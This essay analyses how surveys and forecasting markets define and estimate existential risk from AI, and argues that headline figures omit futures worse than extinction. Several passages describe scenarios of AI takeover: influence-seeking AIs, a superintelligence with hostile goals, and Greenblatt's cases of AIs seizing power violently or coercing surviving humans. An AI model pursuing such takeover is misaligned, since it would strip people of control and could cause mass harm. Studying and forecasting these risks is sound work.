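Writers outside the survey are just as divided over what disempowerment means. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov (2025) complains that people take it either to imply extinction or to be a good outcome. Nesov adds that many people already feel both disempowered and fine, and one of the summit respondents similarly asked how much control most of us have over our time today. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov considers it likely that humans will survive without power, with no limits on the quality of life that fairly modest resources can provide. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses the word for something close to the opposite, explaining in a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*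 that the term there mainly means perpetual oppression or extinction. Nesov and Dung could therefore both put the probability of disempowerment at 25% and be worried about quite different things.

The survey also asked which risks deserve more of the field's effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 chose "more" or "much more" for human takeovers that AI makes possible, such as a permanent authoritarian state, which was the strongest preference in the survey. As with AI Impacts' follow-up questions, it is unclear whether rule by a few humans counts as disempowerment, so the headline figure may leave out much of the risk that respondents most wanted the field to work on.

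### Objections to the summit sample

One critic objected that the summit's guests came largely from one cluster of views, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic disliked the whole procedure of inviting people partly because they agree, giving them memos by the cluster's most prominent members, polling them, and presenting the result as the view of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on human takeovers.

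An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeovers. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos the organisers promoted, and many attendees had probably already thought about these questions or answered before reading much. The organiser thought the influence was real but smaller than the critic implied.

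Another commenter named five groups that think about existential risk but don't fit the cluster, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Pause AI campaigners and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Another objection was that people who consider advanced AI distant or harmless rarely become AI safety leaders.

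These are good reasons not to treat 25% as the opinion of experts in general, but they are much weaker reasons to dismiss the confusion over "disempowerment". If people who share offices, reading lists and friends can't agree on what the word covers, a more varied group is unlikely to do better.

### "Drastically less than it could have been"

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, avoided the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" in the two questions he asked for *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent them to about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 (38%) replied. The recipients included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy.

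Both questions asked for the probability that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

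The phrase has an advantage over the summit's wording because it refers directly to value, and "overall" can include the lives of animals and digital minds. But like Bostrom's definition, it compares outcomes with the best feasible future, so a comfortable but stagnant future, extinction and mass suffering all count as lost value. Respondents don't have to say whether the future they have in mind is better or worse than an empty one.

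One respondent, who gave 20% to both questions, found the phrase confusing because it could describe a great future that might have been far greater, or a destroyed world or one with "very negative utility". The respondent tried to "split the difference", and would have given a lower probability for the terrible outcomes alone and a higher one for the broader reading. The median therefore includes a 20% that isn't this respondent's probability of either event.

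Other comments described very different futures. A respondent who gave 98% and 96% pictured "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips", which is close to an empty future. Another included cases where AI moulds human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, even though people might have hated the idea had they developed differently. A third listed among the dangers a happiness drug that everyone ends up taking and that might leave humanity content to live like monks.

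Readers also argued about how much loss is "drastic". Bensinger would count a future with 90% of the possible value as an existential catastrophe, while others thought most people would reserve the term for losing well over half. Bensinger had deliberately given respondents no threshold, reasoning that someone who expects failed AI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value needn't care whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. That is a fair response to worries about mild losses, but it doesn't address outcomes worse than extinction. If an empty future is worth nothing, extinction destroys 100% of the value, and anything worse destroys more than 100%. One reader proposed asking about several thresholds, from 1% to 99%, but even the highest would have grouped an empty world with a world of torture.

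### Five scenarios and a sixth box

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked specialists which kinds of AI catastrophe they find most likely. They wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies (56%). Their list of organisations included the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, so at least some of those they approached had thought hard about futures worse than extinction.

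The survey used the definition of an existential catastrophe from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if different decisions about developing, deploying or governing AI could have prevented it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett specified that this included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader pointed out that, taken literally, the "due to AI" criterion also covers a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. The researchers had intended this, but conceded that respondents might not have understood it that way.

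The median probability of such a catastrophe at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next fifty years the median was 5%. It rose to 25% on the assumption that people from effective altruism and related movements do no more work on AI safety and governance.

Respondents then assumed that a catastrophe due to AI had happened and assigned probabilities to five scenarios and an "other" option. Two of the scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

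| Scenario | What goes wrong | Outcome given in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | The future contains very little of what we value |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
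| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about | Humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans worse | An existential catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI | An existential catastrophe |

None of the five scenarios describes suffering. The first describes a shortage of value, the next two describe a loss of influence, and the last two only repeat the umbrella term. A respondent could imagine mass misery under any of them, because they are defined by how a catastrophe starts, not by what life is like afterwards. Mass misery perhaps fits most naturally under misuse. The examples of misuse in Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), which explained the survey to a wider audience, included a dictatorship that uses AI to crush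 dissent and entrench itself forever. The description that respondents saw had no such example.

The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The "other" scenarios may include suffering outcomes, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report only that some respondents described theirs, that most of these had no public write-up, and that the rest had been studied less than the five listed. At least a few were variations on the AI takeover scenarios already in the table.

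If "other" consisted entirely of futures worse than extinction, their probability would be about 2%, which is 20% of the 10% median for any AI catastrophe. The actual figure could be higher, since the superintelligence and misuse categories might also include such futures, or lower, since "other" might contain none.

Several survey respondents also noted that the scenarios overlapped, and respondents' median self-reported confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke (2021) warns that a vague term lets people answer different questions, a failure that can be "silent" because the organisers average the answers without noticing. About ten test respondents had talked through the survey aloud beforehand, but that hadn't solved the problem.

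Clarke offers "at least 10% reduction in the value of the future" as a more precise concept than "existential catastrophe". It sets a clearer threshold, but the category would still include both a mediocre future and a hellish one. Clarke's main advice, to ask more open questions or hold interviews, is more promising. However, the sample question is about the major causes of a catastrophe, so an interviewer would also have to ask what the world looks like afterwards.

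### The broader question got the lower answer

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about a catastrophe that includes war and misuse, while Bensinger's second question covers only AI systems that don't do what people intended. The broader event should get the higher probability, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's question.

Different samples explain some of the gap. Among respondents who named their employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The MIRI respondents' mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%, but the median among respondents from the other named organisations was 26%, so MIRI alone can't account for the gap. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked for a number, whereas the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make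 low answers seem normal. One of that survey's organisers also thought some respondents might have skipped the definition and taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction.

Alexander made that substitution when he summarized the results as showing that specialists give about a 10% chance that unaligned AI "will result in human extinction". The 10% also included outcomes in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential, and on average respondents attributed about a quarter of the risk to war and misuse.

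### What an answer of 25% could mean

Three hypothetical specialists, Carla, Dev and Esther, each see a 75% chance of a future worth 100, but they divide the other 25% differently. For simplicity, everything happens before 2100, and the bad outcomes all come from AI systems that don't do what people intended. A comfortable life under AI control is worth 10, extinction 0 and permanent misery −1,000.

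| | Comfort under AI control | Extinction | Misery under AI control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20% | 5% | 0% | 77 |
| Dev | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75 |
| Esther | 5% | 10% | 10% | −24.5 |

Carla, Dev and Esther could all answer 25% in the summit survey, to Bensinger's second question, and in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. Carla and Dev expect futures of nearly equal value, but Esther would prefer an empty future to the one she expects.

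Small differences in how the three read the questions then change their answers. If they don't count a comfortable life as disempowerment, their summit answers become 5%, 25% and 20%. If they take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, their answers to the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey become 5%, 25% and 10%. Either way, Dev looks the most worried, although Esther expects by far the worst future.

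The three wordings differ most over a scenario in which a human regime uses obedient AI to keep everyone else in misery permanently. A respondent who gives this a 25% chance should report the full 25% under misuse in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. In the summit survey, the answer depends on whether humanity counts as disempowered while a few humans rule. Bensinger's second question excludes this case because the AI does what the people deploying it want. One of Bensinger's respondents noted that the deployers' intentions might be bad for the future. This respondent read the question as being about AI that makes the future worse and answered 56%, but said they would have answered 38% to the literal wording.

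## Forecasting tournaments and platforms that count survivors

Forecasting platforms try to rule out the kind of ambiguity that troubled Bensinger's respondents, because someone eventually has to settle each question and award points or money. Each question therefore has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Population size makes a good criterion because people who disagree about what makes life worth living can still agree that a tenth of humanity has died.

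A question can be easy to settle and still miss what people want to know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend a mix of questions, some easy to settle and some plainly important. When forecasters considered the worst outcomes of AI later that year, the headline questions all measured outcomes by how many people would survive.

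### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions. The 169 participants were split roughly evenly between the two groups. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. For questions that nobody could settle for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

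The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
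| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the two groups had four months to persuade each other and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Members of each group also disagreed widely among themselves, which the medians don't show. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty.

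These forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the expectations behind them soon looked too low. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but training GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million by early 2023. The tournament's main questions were also not conditional on powerful AI arriving, unlike AI Impacts' five-option question. When superforecasters were later told to assume that powerful AI would exist by 2070, their forecast for extinction more than quadrupled.

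The gap between the catastrophe and extinction rows is large. Judging by the medians, both groups thought that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, more than 5,000 people would probably survive. Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Both arguments are reasons to expect survivors, but both could be right in a world where AI has taken over and the survivors' lives are terrible.

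A reader of the AI results asked why a tournament named after existential risk had covered only extinction and catastrophe. Someone who hadn't helped set the questions replied that these outcomes were probably easier to define. Another reader wanted future tournaments to include a "hellscape" in which AI makes life worse for most people, with little chance of improvement. The institute asked about a wider range of outcomes in a follow-up study in 2023.

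### Extinction questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Its main question on the subject is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). As of October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered it and the combined forecast was 1%. A copy of the question from the following month also showed 1%.

The criteria for this question define "human" narrowly, and Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* repeats them word for word. A human is a biological creature who descends from people living around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or who could have children with those people. AIs and "ems" (human minds copied onto computers) don't count. The question resolves as no if the people running Metaculus know of even one living human anywhere in the universe.

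A second question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), has a higher threshold and names a cause. It stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The question comes from *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), which specified that the fall could happen at any time before 2100 and that AI had to be "a proximate cause".

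AI alone gets 2% while extinction from every cause gets 1%, which looks odd. The more likely reason is that different people answered the two questions, and far fewer answered the second, but the different thresholds could also explain it. If 3,000 people survived in a bunker, the 5,000 question would settle as yes and the extinction question as no. The same would happen if the population fell below 5,000 and later recovered.

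will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) replaces the fixed date with one that depends on progress in AI. The combined forecast of 142 people was 2% in late October 2025. A forecaster who expects AGI (artificial general intelligence) soon has to fit the whole 2% into a few years, so it implies more danger per year than 2% by 2100 would.

The oldest set of questions about AI and population losses is Metaculus's Ragnarök series, begun in October 2018. In these questions, a catastrophe is the loss of at least 10% of the population within five years, and near extinction is a catastrophe that goes on to reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years. In September 2023, forecasts weighted by users' track records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% and that of near extinction through AI at 3.39%. Both had roughly doubled since June 2022. The forecast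 probability of near extinction through AI was more than ten times that of near extinction through all the other listed causes combined.

Parts of the series have more recent figures. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to AI. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe.

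A related question concerns an even greater loss, in which the population falls below 400 million by 2100. That would mean losing more than 95% of a population of eight billion. If it happens, forecasters see a 22% chance of extinction within the next 20 years, and so a 78% chance that humans survive at least that long. Metaculus also has a question about when the last human would die if AI caused extinction, with a median answer in 2046, but there seems to be no question about what life would be like for the survivors of a collapse to 400 million.

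### How the questions would settle in two terrible futures

Suppose two futures both begin well before 2100 and within five years of AGI. In the first, an AI takes over without killing many people and keeps eight billion people in permanent misery. In the second, humans die out within a few years of an AI takeover, and the remaining machines run vast numbers of digital minds that suffer.

| Question | Forecast | Billions survive in misery | Humans die out and digital minds suffer |
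|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters) and 12% (AI experts), 2022 | No | Yes |
| Tournament: AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% and 3%, 2022 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus: extinction before 2100 | 1%, November 2025 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus: AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | 2%, October 2025 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus: 10% population loss, any cause | 33%, October 2025 | No | Yes |
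| Metaculus: near extinction through AI | 3.39%, September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus: extinct five years after AGI | 2%, October 2025 | No | Yes, if only biological humans count |

The first future gets the same answers as one in which AI cures every disease and nobody dies early. If the takeover killed a tenth of humanity, the answer to the two 10% questions would be yes, but because of the deaths, not the misery. The second future gets the same answers as one in which humans die out and nothing follows.

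Precise criteria keep people from answering different questions, but they still leave out suffering outcomes. They also produce some odd results. If an AI kept 4,000 people alive in a comfortable reserve, that would count as extinction in the tournament but not in the main Metaculus question. In the discussion of the Manifold version, one user points out that the question would resolve yes if every human moved into a computer, since only biological humans count. This would be true even if everybody had moved voluntarily and was enjoying it.

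An estimate of existential risk that someone made by combining several Metaculus forecasts had the same limit. When a reader objected that existential risk is broader than extinction, the person who made the estimate agreed and added that AI might destroy humanity's potential without any deaths, which the Ragnarök questions wouldn't capture.

### Questions about happiness and digital minds

The question about extinction five years after AGI is part of a series, and two other questions in the series come closer to the missing outcome. One asks how happy people will be. In October 2025, its 49 forecasters expected a score of 5.18, with a range of 4.51 to 6.58. This seems to be the closest Metaculus comes to measuring misery, and a very low score would at least be a warning. But a single score for humanity can't distinguish a mediocre life for everyone from a good life for most and agony for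 the rest. It also covers only humans, and only if some survive.

The other is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be their population?* (2024). In one copy of the question, 25 forecasters gave a median of about 800,000 and a middle 50% range of 3,500 to 333 million. They gave a 3.6% chance of more than 10¹⁶ digital people, over a million times the number of humans alive today. In a companion question by will_aldred, forecasters gave only a 1% chance that human minds would have been uploaded by then.

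A population of 10¹⁶ would be large enough for suffering or happiness on an astronomical scale. Forecasters have given a numerical estimate for the first requirement of an s-risk, the existence of huge numbers of digital minds, but have not addressed whether those minds would have good lives.

Metaculus has also asked more directly about values, in a question on whether there will be a "positive transition" to a world with radically smarter AI, meaning that the main influence on history follows "widely held moral ideals". A negative transition therefore includes extinction and hell, but also a comfortable world whose rulers ignore those ideals. A positive transition may also involve suffering, because widely held moral ideals today permit factory farming and could just as easily permit the mistreatment of digital minds.

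One user in the Manifold discussion tried to work out the chance of extinction before 2030 from this question and others. The calculation ran as follows:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance that superintelligence follows within three years
- a 50% chance that the transition is negative
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of humanity
- a 40% chance that extinction follows such a loss.

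The product is 3.6%, and the user thought the true figure was higher because the steps are correlated. For the fourth step, the user had a forecast for a negative transition but none for how negative it would be, so they used a forecast about death tolls and admitted that the fit was loose. The calculation therefore leaves out a negative transition in which everyone survives but lives in misery.

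### Measurable harms other than death

Forecasting questions can count harms other than death. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, asked which events would most change their forecasts of AI-caused extinction, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One of these, on "administrative disempowerment", would resolve as yes if any of several events happened by 2030, such as AI systems freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer.

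These criteria describe a loss of freedom rather than a loss of life, and an official or journalist could check them without deciding whether the people affected would be better off dead. Someone could write similar thresholds for hunger, forced labour or imprisonment and apply them to most of humanity. These thresholds wouldn't measure whether life was worse than not existing, but unlike the headcounts, they would distinguish an oppressed population of eight billion from a thriving one.

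However, the study used these questions only as early warnings of extinction. Eight superforecasters rated how much they expected the answer to each question to change their forecast that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people. The disempowerment question ranked second among the leading questions, behind one about large-scale deaths from AI and a weak response to them. A question about an event that made lasting misery much more likely without affecting the chance of extinction would have scored zero.

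The study's questions later appeared on Manifold. On one beginning *Conditional on the following events*, the chance of AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people stood at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens before 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. Only two people had traded on it, so these figures are little more than private opinions.

### "A fate worse than extinction" on Manifold

On Manifold, users bet with a play currency called mana, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. Anyone can create a question and decide how to settle it, so the wording varies far more than on Metaculus.

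Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* explicitly includes an outcome missing from the other questions. It concerns the claim that before 2075 humanity will be extinct "or have suffered a fate worse than extinction" because of smarter-than-human AI. Humanity includes any non-biological successors that people voluntarily become, so choosing to move into computers wouldn't count as extinction. In 2100 the creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and other experts on what probability people should have given this claim in 2023. The market price was 38%, with 17 traders.

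Both terrible futures in the table would make the claim true, provided that people judge the misery to be worse than extinction. The claim therefore covers the worst outcomes better than any of the headcounts. But it joins them to extinction with an "or", so the 38% could be entirely about extinction, and a trader who thought so would have no way to show it. The price is also a guess about what a future panel will say, rather than a direct probability of the claim. One user expected hindsight to distort the panel's answers enormously. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis reasonably well.

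Other Manifold questions merge the outcomes in different ways. *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?*, with 16 traders, defines doom as extinction "or outcomes that are similarly bad". *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* counts an outcome as okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and spares existing humans from death "or any other awful fates". An outcome could fail this test if the universe were empty, disappointing or horrible.

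*What's My P(doom) in 2025?* has the most thoughtful definition of doom: a future in which humans don't get long, enjoyable lives and their deaths don't lead to other beings getting such lives instead. The definition depends on how well anyone lives rather than on human survival, so a universe of happy machines with no humans would not count as doom. But an empty universe and a universe of torture both would. Seven people traded on the question, which the creator was to resolve by reporting a personal opinion.

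Only one of these questions gives bad survival a separate answer. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* has 55 traders and takes its five options from an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

| Option | Description | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI doesn't have a huge impact | 0.7% |
| Futurama | Great advances, and civilisation recognisably continues | 38% |
| AI-Dystopia | Great harm, but civilisation recognisably continues | 18% |
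| Singularia | AI acts on its own as "benevolent gods" | 34% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI causes "our extinction or similar" | 9% |

The surveys lack a probability for outcomes worse than extinction, and this question doesn't provide one either. Dystopia gets 18%, twice the 9% for extinction, but great harm could mean mass unemployment and constant surveillance, which most people would much prefer to human extinction. The worst futures may not count as dystopia. If an AI kept humanity in misery, civilisation might not recognisably continue, and no option covers malevolent gods. The creator promises to choose the closest option if none applies, which for such a future could well be "extinction or similar". Both the 18% and the 9% could therefore include an unknown share of outcomes worse than extinction.

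The creator says the market is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and may use its prices to help decide the result in 2150.

Searches under several wordings found no question on Metaculus or Manifold about mass suffering alone. The closest may be a Manifold question, listed in Ihor Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, about what AI will make of the universe, but it assumes that AI has wiped out humanity.

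### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

Even on the clear extinction questions, a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to receive the reward, a problem ordinary forecasts don't have.

One simple scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. If someone believes the chance of extinction is *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is lowest when *q* = *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. But the first term applies only if humanity dies out, and then nobody is left to be penalised. The remaining term, (1 − *p*)*q*², is lowest at *q* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, so even someone who thinks extinction has a 40% chance would get the best score by reporting zero.

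Betting produces the same result. Suppose that a share in human survival costs 98 mana and pays 100 if humans are still around. A trader who sees a 10% chance of extinction should normally refuse to buy it, because it is worth only 90 on average. But the share loses only if the trader is dead, so any trader who survives to spend the mana makes a profit of 2. The opposite share, which pays out on extinction, seems underpriced at 2 mana, but nobody would be alive to collect. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* therefore predicts that extinction markets will lean towards no.

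Some Metaculus users have joked that the best strategy on the 2100 question is to enter the lowest possible number. One user replied that the reward is too remote to influence anybody, roughly estimating a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and perhaps a 15% chance that a living user will still care about the score. Together these give about a one in ten thousand chance that the reward will matter to a given user, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. The same user conceded that the argument for lowballing is stronger on questions with nearer dates. Will_aldred's question is due to resolve by 2036, when most of its forecasters could still expect to be alive if humanity is.

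The incentive to bet on survival is also limited. Scrooge McDuck, an anonymous poster who set up Manifold markets on the subject in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, notes that people who bet on survival can put their stake to better use than earning a small profit many years away. So nobody has much reason to push the price up when it is too low, and few people have much reason to push it down when it is too high. A comment on *AI Doom Markets* describes the result as "mana-weighted polls". The prices show what people with mana feel like saying, which may be worth knowing, but traders lack the incentive to correct wrong prices that makes markets useful elsewhere.

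Whether traders could collect on a correct bet about an outcome worse than extinction depends on who suffers. If humans die out and digital minds suffer, nobody can collect, just as with an empty future. If an AI keeps billions of people in misery, the winners are alive, but it is hard to imagine Manifold still operating or a mana balance mattering to them. If a human regime oppressed most of the population, some traders might be among the rulers, but they would be unlikely to want the question resolved as yes.

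If humans flourish while digital minds suffer, the platform would still exist and winners could enjoy their winnings, so forecasters would still have an incentive to be honest. A betting market could therefore reward people for foreseeing this future better than it could for any other future worse than extinction. But the question would be hard to resolve, because people would first have to agree on which machines can suffer and whether they do. They would probably argue longer about whether this future had happened than about any of the others.

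Forecasters can avoid the problem by betting on something that will be known while everyone is still alive. A Manifold question from 2024, with 49 traders, resolves to the median probability that AI researchers give to "extremely bad" outcomes in AI Impacts' survey. In March 2026 its creator extended the deadline to wait for the results of the 2024 survey. The winners will be able to collect, but the survey question whose answer they are forecasting merges extinction with all worse outcomes.

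## The forecasting study that dropped dystopia and added a well-being threshold

The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI when it ended. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why. Its main question left out dystopia, but a side survey asked how well people would live if they survived.

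*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had suggested the first of them. For eight weeks the two groups argued on a forum and in video calls, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

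The headline question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any of three events would count:

- humanity goes extinct
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the two months, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

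The output criterion adds less to the headcount criterion than it seems to. Annual output of $1 trillion is $125 for each of eight billion people, and few could live on that. One sceptic calculated that a collapse that deep implied the death of at least 85% of the population. An AI that kept eight billion people in misery would probably run an economy far above the limit, so the answer to the catastrophe question would be no. The study's separate question on economic growth excluded production by AIs that humans don't control. If the catastrophe question had also excluded it, an AI takeover could have counted as a collapse even if everyone survived, whether they were miserable or comfortable.

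One participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which an AI takes over but humans don't die out, at least not immediately. In one example, the AI keeps humans in order to trade with distant aliens. The participant now gave about 10% to a takeover without extinction. Because of the study's definition, this looks like a ten-point drop in worry in the results, although the participant had mostly moved probability from one kind of AI takeover to another.

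### Why the definition has no dystopia

The study's definition resembles Ord's but leaves out dystopia. Josh Rosenberg, the study's lead author, later explained that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but after several interviews with experts it still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. The destruction of humanity's long-term potential was even harder to define. The team's advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

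The difficulty is real, but the collapse criteria the team adopted are also hard to check, since nobody can confirm a million years of low output until they have passed. Those criteria are still precise enough that forecasters know exactly which event they are estimating. A definition of dystopia could be precise in the same way if it set a level of well-being and a length of time, and the side survey later used a level of well-being.

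In an exchange with Rosenberg, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He expects the economy to grow enormously and whoever is in power to keep some humans alive, so output and population could both stay above the definition's limits. In a separate comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, he put the probability of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

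Greenblatt described several such futures. AIs might seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or even billions, and leave the survivors a tiny share of a vast economy. They might gain control without mass killing, by allying with a powerful country or by earning most of the world's wealth under ordinary property rights. They might kill nearly everyone but freeze some people and later give humanity a modest share of resources. Or they might keep people alive for their own purposes and force them to do things they never agreed to.

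Only the last of these clearly suggests suffering, and Greenblatt accepts that people may not find the peaceful scenarios very bad. He counts them because humanity loses its long-term potential. He didn't say how the other three quarters divide among the scenarios, so his estimate gives no probability for futures worse than extinction. But it shows that someone about as worried as the concerned group could think most of the danger lies in futures where people survive.

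Rosenberg welcomed the details and said the institute would use them to word future questions about AI takeover. He thought the key was to define AI control of resources and power, and he liked Greenblatt's suggestion to ask whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Greenblatt agreed but added the condition that either people hadn't intended these AIs as successors or the AIs had turned out badly misaligned. He regretted that the wording had to be so complicated.

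A question built on this test would measure disempowerment better than the summit survey's wording did. But it would still put an AI that tortures everyone in the same category as one that could torture them but treats them well.

Rosenberg also defended the original definition because, judging by the forecasts, it seemed to have captured much of the risk as the concerned participants saw it. The side survey is a way to check this.

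### Eleven ways the century could end

One of the participants suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote eleven, worded so that no two could both be true, and asked everyone how likely each was by 2100. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Participants had to assume that nothing other than AI would cause extinction. These are the medians:

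| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI is in use, and well-being is above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
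| Powerful AI is in use, and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI itself, without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists, but people don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each row has its own median, and the participant in the middle changes from row to row. Adding several rows therefore gives only a rough total.

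Even so, one contrast is too large to be an artifact of adding the rows. The three extinction rows add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and about 0.06% for the sceptics. The two rows on low well-being add up to 3% for the concerned group and 6.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics rated low well-being about a hundred times as likely as extinction and about twice as likely as the concerned group did. For low well-being through human misuse, for which the survey's example was a global surveillance state, the sceptics' median of 4% was higher than the answers of at least three quarters of the concerned participants.

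The sceptics were more worried than the concerned participants about low well-being, though the headline figures of 20% and 0.12% would lead a reader to expect them to be much less worried about every bad outcome. The concerned participants put more of their probability on AI either wiping people out or making them very happy, while the sceptics spread theirs over mediocre and disappointing futures.

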